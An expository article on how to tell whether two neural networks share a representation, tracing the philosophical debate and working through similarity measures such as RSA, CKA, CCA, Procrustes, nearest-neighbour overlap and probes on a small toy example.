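# Whether two neural networks share a representation, and how far the answer depends on the means of description

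## What it means to ask whether two networks share a representation

Representational comparison is the study of whether two systems internally encode the same inputs in the same way. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, a network and a brain, or two people. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study the problem under at least half a dozen names. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces it back to Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people see colours differently. With artificial networks, a researcher can read every internal number, but this is of limited help because the numbers in two networks have no common format, and the researcher has to decide which differences count before comparing them.

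### Layers, activations and the activation matrix

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which the next layer takes as its input. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each category. The hidden layers produce the lists in between, and no one decides in advance what the numbers in those lists mean. Each position in a layer's list is called a unit, or neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the unit's activation.

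To compare two networks, a researcher runs N inputs through the first and records the activations at a layer with D units in an activation matrix, X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Running the same inputs in the same order through the other network gives a second matrix, Y, which may have a different number of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a network's representation at a layer as its activation matrix. A representation in this sense is a set of measurements on chosen inputs, and other inputs would give a different matrix.

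Two networks with two units each are small enough to check by hand:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |

Suppose matrices X and Y record the responses of networks A and B to the same inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each of two units. The first unit responds identically in both networks, but the second responds ten times as strongly in B. Y is therefore X with its second column multiplied by ten, and anyone who knows this can convert either matrix into the other without loss. However, input 1 is equally far from inputs 2 and 3 in A, while in B it is ten times as far from input 2 as from input 3. Whether A and B share a representation depends on whether this change in relative distances counts as a difference.

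In the toy pair, the columns already line up. In real networks only the rows do, because the experimenter fed both networks the same inputs. A unit's role depends on the random starting weights and the course of training, so unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another. Even within one network the numbering is arbitrary. If unit 7 and unit 12 swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. Most similarity measures (formulas that turn X and Y into one score) therefore ignore the order of the columns, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Outputs are easier to match, since the designers of two classifiers can make the third output mean "cat" in both. But matching outputs don't show that two networks share a representation, because networks can give similar answers using dissimilar representations.

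### What depends on the answer

Suppose an engineer has built a monitor for network A, a small classifier that reads the activations and raises an alarm on certain inputs. It adds the two activations and raises the alarm when the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only for input 4. Attached unchanged to B, it goes off for inputs 2 and 4. If the engineer first divides B's second unit by ten, it works again. An interpretation, such as the claim that a certain direction in activation space stands for French text, also carries over only if somebody knows the map between the networks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* reported in January 2026 that researchers had found a way to do such mapping between language models, translating one model's internal representations of sentences into another's. The article is mainly about a larger claim, the "Platonic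 representation hypothesis" that four researchers at MIT put forward in 2024, which holds that very different models are converging on one representation of the world behind their data. Whether that claim is true depends on how one measures similarity. So do the results of many comparisons with brains, which neuroscientists use to infer which artificial network best captures some perceptual process. In those comparisons, the lack of a counterpart for unit 7 is an even more obvious obstacle, and *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) starts from the need to define which units of a model correspond to which channels of a brain recording.

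### The dispute over state spaces

The question came to neural networks from philosophy. Paul Churchland had argued since the 1980s for what his critics called state-space semantics, which he later summarised in *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007). On this view, concepts are points, regions or trajectories in the activation space of a population of neurons, which has one axis per neuron, and concepts close together in that space are similar in meaning.

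Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland's account explains similarity of meaning only within one person's mind. To say that your concept of a dog is close to mine, we must first place both in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same axes. The axes in Churchland's account stand for meaningful properties, so we must already know when two axes mean the same thing, which Fodor and Lepore called "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

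Laakso and Cottrell (1998; longer version 2000), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can be compared without matching their axes. If closeness in activation space is what carries meaning, then two spaces represent the same things when their points have the same distance relations, regardless of which axes they use or how many. Their procedure takes the Euclidean distance between every pair of rows of X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists. For m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together preserves the distances, and scaling them uniformly doesn't change the correlation. Stretching a single axis does change it, so the toy networks don't count as identical under this measure. Shepard and Chipman had already compared sets of relations among objects in psychology in 1970, and neuroscientists now call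 the procedure representational similarity analysis (RSA).

Laakso and Cottrell tried it on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks different "sensory systems" by encoding the samples in four ways. The first was a list of 12 light intensities scaled to between 0 and 1, and the second wrote the same intensities as 96 binary digits. The third spread each intensity over five units as a bell-shaped bump. The fourth supplied only the sample's serial number, one digit per input unit, which still hinted at the colour because the samples came sorted by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights, then correlated the distances at the hidden layer.

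Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings stayed above 0.8 among the first three encodings, and were somewhat lower when one of the networks used the serial-number encoding. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, while those with three to ten agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each of the two encodings used.

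This answers the worry about the number of axes rather well. The evidence about encodings is weaker than it looks. The light intensities and their bell-shaped version had distance correlations of nearly 1 before any network saw them, so agreement at the hidden layer is unsurprising. The binary version started at about 0.6 with both, and training does seem to have brought those networks closer. The serial numbers were the hard case because they started almost uncorrelated with the rest. In the second experiment, networks trained on them correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on light readings, though both had learned the same five colour names. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, and they may be right. They conclude only that individuals with different sensory organs may represent the world in similar ways. The binary networks support this, but the correlation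 of 0.3 shows that learning the same task does not guarantee similar representations.

Churchland called the result a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different challenge. The axes of the spaces that Laakso and Cottrell compared are neurons, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Showing that two brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states is like showing that tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which is interesting but isn't a theory of meaning. They also described two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them has a further axis for animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Their concepts of a rock coincide on the three shared axes, but hardly anyone would call the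 concepts similar.

Fodor and Lepore's rock example fails as a criticism of the distance method because it assumes that one fits the smaller space inside the larger and compares only the overlap, which Laakso and Cottrell do not do. If one space has an extra axis for liveliness, on which rocks rank above turtles, the distance between rocks and turtles changes and the correlation falls, provided the inputs include turtles. If the inputs were all minerals, and all equally lively, the disagreement would not show. The other half of Fodor and Lepore's reply holds, because Laakso and Cottrell took from Churchland the premise that closeness in activation space captures meaning. For a reader who rejects that premise, their correlation is only a fact about geometry. Fodor and Lepore's further point, that things are similar only in some respect, applies to the geometry too.

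### The choices behind a comparison

To get a single number, Laakso and Cottrell had to choose which samples to show the networks, which layer to read, which distance to use and which changes of layout to ignore. Other researchers choose differently. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing methods, and treats what it means for two neural systems to be alike as an open question. Breaking each method down into its descriptive resources, which together form its probing language, makes the methods easier to compare. The toy pair shows how much the answer depends on each resource.

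- The inputs. Show the networks only inputs 1 and 3, and the two activation matrices are identical, entry for entry.
- The transformations to ignore. A change that leaves a measure's score the same is an invariance of that measure. Klabunde and colleagues list six common families: reorderings of the units, rotations and reflections, uniform rescalings, shifts, invertible linear maps, and invertible linear maps combined with shifts. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot tell A from B. One that ignores only rotations, shifts and uniform rescalings can.
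- The probes. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations, leaving the network itself untouched. A linear probe reads the second unit equally well from A and from B if its weights may be as large as it likes. Under a cap on the weights B has the advantage, because there a weight one tenth the size does the same work.
- The target properties. Someone who only wants to know whether an input belongs to the pair 1 and 2 or to the pair 3 and 4 needs the first unit alone, and finds no difference between the networks.
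- The units of description. One can describe a layer neuron by neuron, by directions that mix several neurons, or by the entries of a dictionary of features that another model has learned. Neuron by neuron, A and B agree up to a factor of ten in one place. Along the direction that adds the two neurons, inputs 2 and 3 coincide in A (both give 1) and lie far apart in B (10 against 1).

Deciding whether two networks share a representation, or whether one pair is more alike than another, requires a baseline as well as a similarity score. A correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated networks would score on the same inputs.

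### Two extremes

The extremes show most clearly how much these choices can affect the result. The strictest comparison matches each unit with the unit of the same number in the other network. If we swap the two units of network A, its first column changes from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0, 1), and the correlation between the old and new columns is zero. Under this comparison, a network fails to match a renumbered copy of itself, even though renumbering doesn't change what it computes.

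Searching for the best pairing of units fixes this case, but the search can fail if the representation is rotated. Rotating A's four points by 45 degrees about the origin leaves every distance between inputs unchanged, but each old unit then has a correlation of ±0.71 with both new units, so no unit has a proper counterpart. The effect is much stronger in wide layers. If D units are uncorrelated and equally variable, a random rotation leaves a typical correlation of about 1/√D between an old unit and a new one. With a thousand units that is about 0.03, and even the best match among the thousand reaches only about 0.1. This calculation shows how low a unit-matching score can fall while the geometry stays the same. It does not predict the scores of real networks, because two trained networks need not differ by a random rotation.

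The most lenient standard allows any function as a translator between the networks. If the first network gives every input its own point, there is always a function g with g(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every input i, where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the i-th rows of the two matrices, because g can be a lookup table. If the second network also keeps the inputs distinct, the table can be read backwards. By this standard, any two such networks share everything, even if one is trained and the other has random weights. A network would also share everything with a device that merely numbers the inputs in order of arrival, because the table supplies all the structure that the numbering lacks.

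Requiring the translator to be linear does not always help. A linear translator is a matrix W with XW = Y, and if the rows of X are linearly independent, such a W exists for every possible Y. Independence requires at least as many units as inputs, which is not rare. For example, a layer might have 4,096 units and be tested on 1,000 images. Klabunde and colleagues report this as a standing criticism of measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, since with more units than inputs those measures treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. The toy networks avoid this problem because they have four inputs and only two units. In A, the row for input 4 is the sum of the rows for inputs 2 and 3, and every linear map preserves that relation. A linear translator can therefore take A to B, but not to a network that agrees with A on the first three inputs and puts the fourth at (5, 5). Laakso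 and Cottrell's distance correlation is stricter and treats the stretch between A and B as a difference.

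## Comparing distances and subspaces: RSA, CKA, CCA, Procrustes and shared neighbours

The toy networks A and B differ only in that B's second unit responds ten times as strongly as A's. How much this stretch affects the score depends on the measure, because each measure discards different information. Most of the formulas below need centred columns, so each unit's average over the inputs is first subtracted from its responses. Centring turns the four rows of A into (−½, −½), (−½, ½), (½, −½) and (½, ½). In B the second entry of each row is ten times as large. Below, X and Y stand for the centred matrices, N for the number of inputs, and ‖M‖ for the size of a matrix M, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

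### RSA

RSA, the procedure that Laakso and Cottrell used, correlates the two networks' lists of distances between inputs. With Euclidean distance, the toy pair gives these lists:

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 10 | 1 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 1 | 10 |

To compute the Pearson correlation, we subtract each list's mean (1.14 for A, 7.02 for B), multiply the paired deviations and add the products, which gives 2.51. We then divide by √(0.229 × 108.6) = 4.98, where 0.229 and 108.6 are the two lists' sums of squared deviations, and get 0.50.

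The Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, giving tied distances their average rank. A's list becomes (2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 2.5) and B's becomes (3.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 1.5, 3.5), so the correlation is 12/√(12 × 16) = 0.87. It is higher because the diagonals, 1–4 and 2–3, are the longest distances in both networks. In B they are only half a per cent longer than the next longest distances, but ranking gives that difference the same weight as the jump from 1 to 10.

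Euclidean RSA is always invariant to rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescalings. The Pearson version is also invariant to adding a constant to every distance, and the Spearman version to any change that keeps the distances in the same order. Klabunde and colleagues point out that other distances bring other invariances. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini originally measured how alike two inputs were by correlating their activation patterns across units. This correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average, so the original RSA isn't invariant to rotation. Two papers that both report "RSA" may therefore have used measures with different invariances.

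### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment replaces distances with inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks, although the linear version equals a statistic from 1976, the RV coefficient. The steps are:

1. Compute XXᵀ, an N × N table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first network. Compute YYᵀ for the second.
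2. Treat each table as one long list of N² numbers.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The sum of products of the two tables' entries equals ‖YᵀX‖², so nobody needs to build the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

In the toy pair, XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are diagonal, with entries (1, 1), (1, 100) and (1, 10) respectively. The numerator of CKA is 1² + 10² = 101 and the denominator is √2 × √10,001 = 141.4, so CKA is 101 / 141.4 = 0.71.

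Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings, and centring makes it ignore shifts as well. Stretching a single unit changes the score, but the effect is limited. If B's second unit were s times as strong as A's, CKA would be (1 + s²)/(√2 · √(1 + s⁴)). This gives 0.86 for s = 2 and 0.71 for s = 10, and approaches 0.707 as s grows.

The reason is that CKA weights each direction in activation space by its variance. To see this, break each representation into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th component (up to a constant factor), let uᵢ be the N inputs' positions along it, scaled to unit length, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then:

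CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so a low-variance direction has little effect on the score. Deleting B's first unit leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between B and the damaged copy, although that unit alone separated inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. In trained networks too, removing low-variance components can make a probe much less accurate without a corresponding drop in CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, credit this finding to Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

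CKA also has non-linear versions, which replace the inner product with another function of two inputs, called a kernel. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs. The researcher sets σ as a fraction of the median distance. A smaller fraction makes the score depend more on inputs that lie close together.

### Canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

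Canonical correlation analysis looks for directions that the two networks share. It finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y whose correlation over the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, with the highest possible correlation ρ₂, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. The usual scores are the mean of the p correlations and the mean of their squares, (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p.

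In the toy pair, the first sum can be unit 1 in both networks and the second can be unit 2. Each sum has a correlation of exactly 1 with its counterpart, because correlation does not depend on scale. The mean squared canonical correlation is therefore 1.00, as it is for any two representations related by an invertible linear map, with or without a shift.

CCA therefore does not account for how much variance a direction carries. A direction with 99% of the variance counts as much as one with 0.01%, which may be noise. Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first keeps only the top principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, typically 99%. In A, each unit carries half the variance, so both stay. In B, the second unit carries 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the first as noise. The score is still 1.00 because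 the remaining direction has a perfect counterpart in A, so it does not show that SVCCA has dropped a working unit.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps every direction but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weight of ρᵢ is the sum over X's columns x of |⟨hᵢ, x⟩|, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of units in X. Directions that account for more of the original activations therefore count for more. The toy pair again gets 1.00, since any weighted average of ones is one. The weights come from X alone, so exchanging the two networks can change the score. PWCCA is also not invariant to rotation, because the sums of absolute values depend on the axes.

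### The 2019 theorem

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, and Raghu and colleagues gave a reasonable argument for this invariance. If an invertible matrix M transforms a layer's activations and the next layer's weights absorb the inverse of M, the network computes the same function. Kornblith and colleagues replied with a theorem about any measure s that satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) for every invertible M. If X and Y both have N linearly independent rows, which requires at least N units, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

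To prove this for a layer with D units, add D − N rows to X that are independent of its own rows, which gives an invertible square matrix X′. Do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies XM = Y. Since multiplying by M does not change the measure, the measure does not distinguish X from Y.

CCA also ignores shifts, so it fails even when a network has one unit fewer than there are inputs. If networks A and B have two units each and are given only three inputs, each network places those inputs at the corners of a triangle. A linear map with a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives 1.00 to any two such networks, as long as neither puts its three inputs on a line. Using many more inputs than units avoids the problem, but some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set.

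Kornblith and colleagues' second objection, which applies however many inputs one has, is that linear maps can change how a network trains. In the linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns and when. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the relative size of directions is part of what training produces. This is a good reason to consider scale when studying how training shapes networks, but it matters less if one only wants to know whether the next layer could use the information.

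CKA and CCA are more closely related than this dispute suggests. Computing CKA after rescaling each network's principal components to equal variance gives the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a factor for unequal widths. In the toy pair, this rescaling shrinks B's second unit by a factor of ten and so turns B back into A. Kornblith and colleagues also describe a family of measures, controlled by an adjustable penalty, that ranges from CCA to linear CKA.

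### Procrustes

Procrustes analysis rotates one representation onto the other and measures what is left over. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that makes ‖XQ − Y‖ as small as possible. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. The best Q is UVᵀ. The squared distance that remains is

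‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

where ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the stretches in Σ.

In the toy pair, the stretches are 1 and 10, so the squared distance is 2 + 101 − 22 = 81 and the distance is 9. No rotation reduces this, and each of the four inputs has to move by 4.5. This raw distance ignores only rotations, reflections and, once the columns are centred, shifts. Dividing ‖XᵀY‖* by the sizes of the matrices removes overall scale as well and gives a cosine, ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖) = 11/(√2 × √101) = 0.77.

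Procrustes and CKA are unaffected by the same changes once both are centred and normalised, but they give the toy pair different scores. CKA squares the stretches before adding them, so the first unit supplies 1/101 of the numerator. Procrustes adds them unsquared, so the first unit supplies 1/11 of the sum, and weak directions count for more than they do in CKA.

The angle whose cosine is 0.77, about 39 degrees, also behaves as a distance between networks. If A is within 10 degrees of B and B is within 10 degrees of C, then A is within 20 degrees of C. Williams and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that CKA does not guarantee this. That is a problem for clustering networks, since clustering methods often rely on that guarantee.

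### Shared neighbours

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) dispenses with almost all of the geometry. For each input i, list the k inputs closest to it in the first network, Nₖ(i), and the k closest in the second, N′ₖ(i). The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mKNN = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

A related measure in Klabunde and colleagues' survey divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct entries in the two lists instead of by k. If two lists of ten have five entries in common, mKNN gives 0.50 and the variant gives 5/15, or 0.33, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

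With k = 2, the toy networks score 1.00. In both networks, input 4 is the farthest from input 1, so input 1's two nearest neighbours are inputs 2 and 3. The other inputs follow the same pattern. Stretching the second unit by any amount would not change this. With k = 1, the score is undefined because inputs 2 and 3 are equally close to input 1 in A. Shrinking A's second unit by one per cent breaks the tie and gives an mKNN of 0, while enlarging it by one per cent gives an mKNN of 1.

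With Euclidean distance, rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescalings don't change the mKNN score. Neither does any other change that leaves each input with the same k nearest neighbours, even if it reorders those neighbours or alters the distances to other points. Many researchers use cosine similarity instead, and then shifts can change the score.

### One pair, several scores

The toy pair suggests that mKNN and CCA are lenient and CKA is moderately strict, but this ranking depends on the example. Another example has 100 inputs, in two groups of fifty, recorded in two wide layers. In the first layer, inputs in the same group are at distance 1 and inputs in different groups are at distance 1.01. In the second layer, these distances are 1 and 100.

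| Measure | Network A against B | The two-group layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| mKNN | 1.00 (k = 2) | 1.00 (k = 49) |

Each entry follows from what its measure is invariant to. In the second example, CCA must give 1.00 because the inputs span all the directions that 100 centred points can occupy. Spearman RSA compares only the order of the distances, which is the same in both layers. Pearson RSA ignores the unit of distance and any constant added to it, and with only two distinct distances, rescaling and shifting one list gives the other. Each input's 49 nearest neighbours are the other members of its group in both layers. CKA and Procrustes give low scores because the variance is spread almost evenly over 99 directions in the first layer,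 but lies almost entirely along the line between the groups in the second.

Whether the two layers count as different depends on what they are used for. Without noise, a classifier could separate the groups perfectly in either layer. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added to every unit, a classifier could separate them reliably only in the second layer.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) generalises this kind of case. If CKA is exactly 1, all neighbour lists agree, but they can also all agree when CKA is below 1. Two models whose distances have the same order can therefore pass a test based on mKNN and fail one based on CKA, only because one model's distances are a curved function of the other's. The paper also shows that CKA is fairly insensitive to irregular noise. Noise lowers the score by about half the square of its size relative to the overall spread of distances,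 so noise a tenth as large as the spread lowers it by only about 0.005. Noise that small can still reorder neighbours whose distances differ by less than the size of the noise.

### The layer-matching test

Since the measures disagree, Kornblith and colleagues tested them on a case with an obvious answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score was the one in the same position. They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, reading the activations at four points within each of 12 sublayers.

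| Measure | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct at the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8, 87.8, 95.3, 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 85.4, 86.9, 90.8, 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5, 88.9, 96.1, 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1, 83.7, 76.0, 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6, 95.6, 86.0, 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 92.3, 96.5, 89.1, 98.1 |
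| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 80.6 | 76.5, 73.1, 70.5, 76.2 |

Linear regression here means predicting one network's activations from the other's and measuring the share of variance explained. The test did not include Procrustes, Euclidean RSA or mKNN.

The results in the first column did much to establish CKA. With the output layer left out, there are nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. CCA and PWCCA did no better, and the plain mean of the canonical correlations was right only 1.4% of the time. Researchers widely adopted linear CKA over the next few years, and most did not use the kernel versions because Kornblith and colleagues had found little difference between linear and kernel CKA.

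The Transformer results in the second column received less attention. Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in the Transformers. This may be partly because the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than a sublayer has units, and all the layers had the same width. Both conditions favour CCA. The 99.3% result therefore applies to one family of image networks.

The test also assumes that corresponding layers in separately trained copies are alike, which is sensible but close to what researchers want to find out. Ding and colleagues report that the popular measures often disagree about whether deep networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations.

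Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with an independent measurement of what the layers did. When they made a network eight times as deep, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. A simple classifier trained on each layer in turn stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the extra layers were indeed contributing little.

### Moving CKA without changing the network's behaviour

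That agreement is not guaranteed. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move and the rest stay put. Take a representation X, make a copy, and shift part of the copy a distance c in any direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/q × √d

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stayed in place, m is their average activation vector, q is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and d is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Since CKA ignores shifts, moving one input away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it. For a single outlier, the first factor is therefore 1/(N − 1).

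In the toy network A, the score approaches ⅓ × 1 × √2 = 0.47 as input 4 moves away to infinity. With more inputs, the score falls much further. If a layer has 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001, even though the two representations match exactly on the other 9,999 inputs.

However, the outlier starts to dominate only at a large distance, when c² is comparable to the size of the whole inner-product table, Nq/√d. For the layer just described, it must lie about 30 times as far out as a typical input to lower CKA to roughly 0.7, and about 100 times as far to lower it to 0.1. Davari and colleagues also needed large distances when they moved single images in the last hidden layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network. Moving a whole class was much more effective. When they did so in directions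 that did not cross the boundaries between classes, CKA soon fell to near zero, although the same linear classifier could label more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

Outliers can also raise the score. If two layers place the same few inputs far from the rest, those inputs dominate both tables and CKA is high however the layers represent the other inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA to compare the layers of very large networks and found long runs of late layers that all looked alike. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2022 that a few dominant images with similar characteristics caused this block structure.

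Davari and colleagues then tried to change CKA on purpose. They took a trained network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while producing a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the similarity of all layers and 85.4% when they lowered it. They also made the table resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. In wider networks, they removed the block structure and reproduced the table of a thin network with little change in accuracy. The training goals did not specify how to raise the scores, but in the network they inspected, training had pushed a group of images from a single class far away from everything else, as the formula would suggest.

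These experiments show that CKA does not measure what a network does. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar view in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They joined the first half of one network to the second half of another and found that joined networks that worked well could differ in their CKA scores. They also cite work on networks that learn several tasks in turn, where CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

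A low CKA score for a shifted class is less clearly a mistake, because the distances between the inputs did change, and a monitor that relied on those distances would go wrong. The experiments show that geometry can change without a matching change in accuracy, and CKA measures geometry. Deliberate manipulation also differs from ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications, and they advise most caution with models whose training history is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections.

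They also compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and one with no training, and found fairly high CKA between the early layers of all three, although the filters in those layers looked quite different. This result is weaker and proves little on its own, because filters can differ while the geometry of the activations stays much the same. Better evidence comes from small classifiers trained on each layer, which showed that the layers were not equally useful. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the high scores may depend on the architecture.

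A narrower RBF kernel can make CKA less sensitive to large shifts in part of the data, but it has drawbacks. Davari and colleagues took two artificial clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other. Linear CKA and most RBF versions fell below 0.2, but RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance did not change, because it registers only close neighbours. The same setting did worst of the three RBF versions in the layer-matching test. It also depends more on the particular inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew random subsets of images and recomputed the scores. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while the narrow kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000.

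Researchers can also measure similarity separately for each input. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores each input by comparing its similarities to all the other inputs in one network with the same similarities in the other network. Inputs unlike the training data tended to score lower. From these scores, a researcher can see whether two networks differ slightly on every input or severely on a few, which a single CKA value cannot show.

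## Probes: comparing networks by what can be read out of them

Davari and colleagues showed that geometric measures such as CKA can change a great deal while a classifier can still predict the same labels from a layer. A probe is a small classifier that tests directly what can be predicted from a layer's activations. If one probe can predict a sentence's tense from network A's activations and another can predict it from network B's, both layers carry information about tense, even if their geometries differ.

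### How a probe works

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes the usual way to train a probe. The researcher trains it on inputs s with known labels to turn the activations h(s) into a probability for each label. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. The researcher then reports the probe's score on inputs held back from training.

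Probes can compare two networks in two ways. One is to take a list of properties, train a fresh probe on each network for each property, and see whether the accuracies match. This works for layers of any width, but a match is weak evidence. Two probes for a yes-or-no property may each be right on 90% of inputs and still disagree on 20% of them, if they make their mistakes in different places. (Averaging over random properties instead of a chosen list leads back to scores closely related to CKA.)

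The other way is to train a probe on one network only and apply it to the other, as the engineer did with the alarm for toy network A. This tests whether the networks hold a property in corresponding places, but the result depends on the map between the layers as well as on the probe.

### Why the probe family fixes the verdict

Let Z be the property. The mutual information between Z and the activations is

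I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't fall below H(Z | h). Harding therefore takes a successful probe as proof that the information is present. A failed probe proves much less, since another kind of probe might have succeeded.

If the probe is unrestricted, however, its success tells us little about the network. A layer computes its activations from the input, so it can't hold more information about Z than the input does. If every input produces different activations, the layer holds exactly as much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) applies this to language models and concludes that a rich enough probe recovers whatever the sentence determines. An untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct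 then does as well as a trained one, as it did when any function could serve as a translator. In practice a flexible probe also needs enough labelled data to find the right function. The paper recommends using the best available probe to estimate information and treating ease of extraction as a separate question, which is the one most people who compare networks with probes are asking.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the representation. They built a control task by giving each word a fixed random label, so that "dog" might be class 17 in every sentence. A probe can only predict such labels by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. With invented numbers, a probe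 that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, and one that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points.

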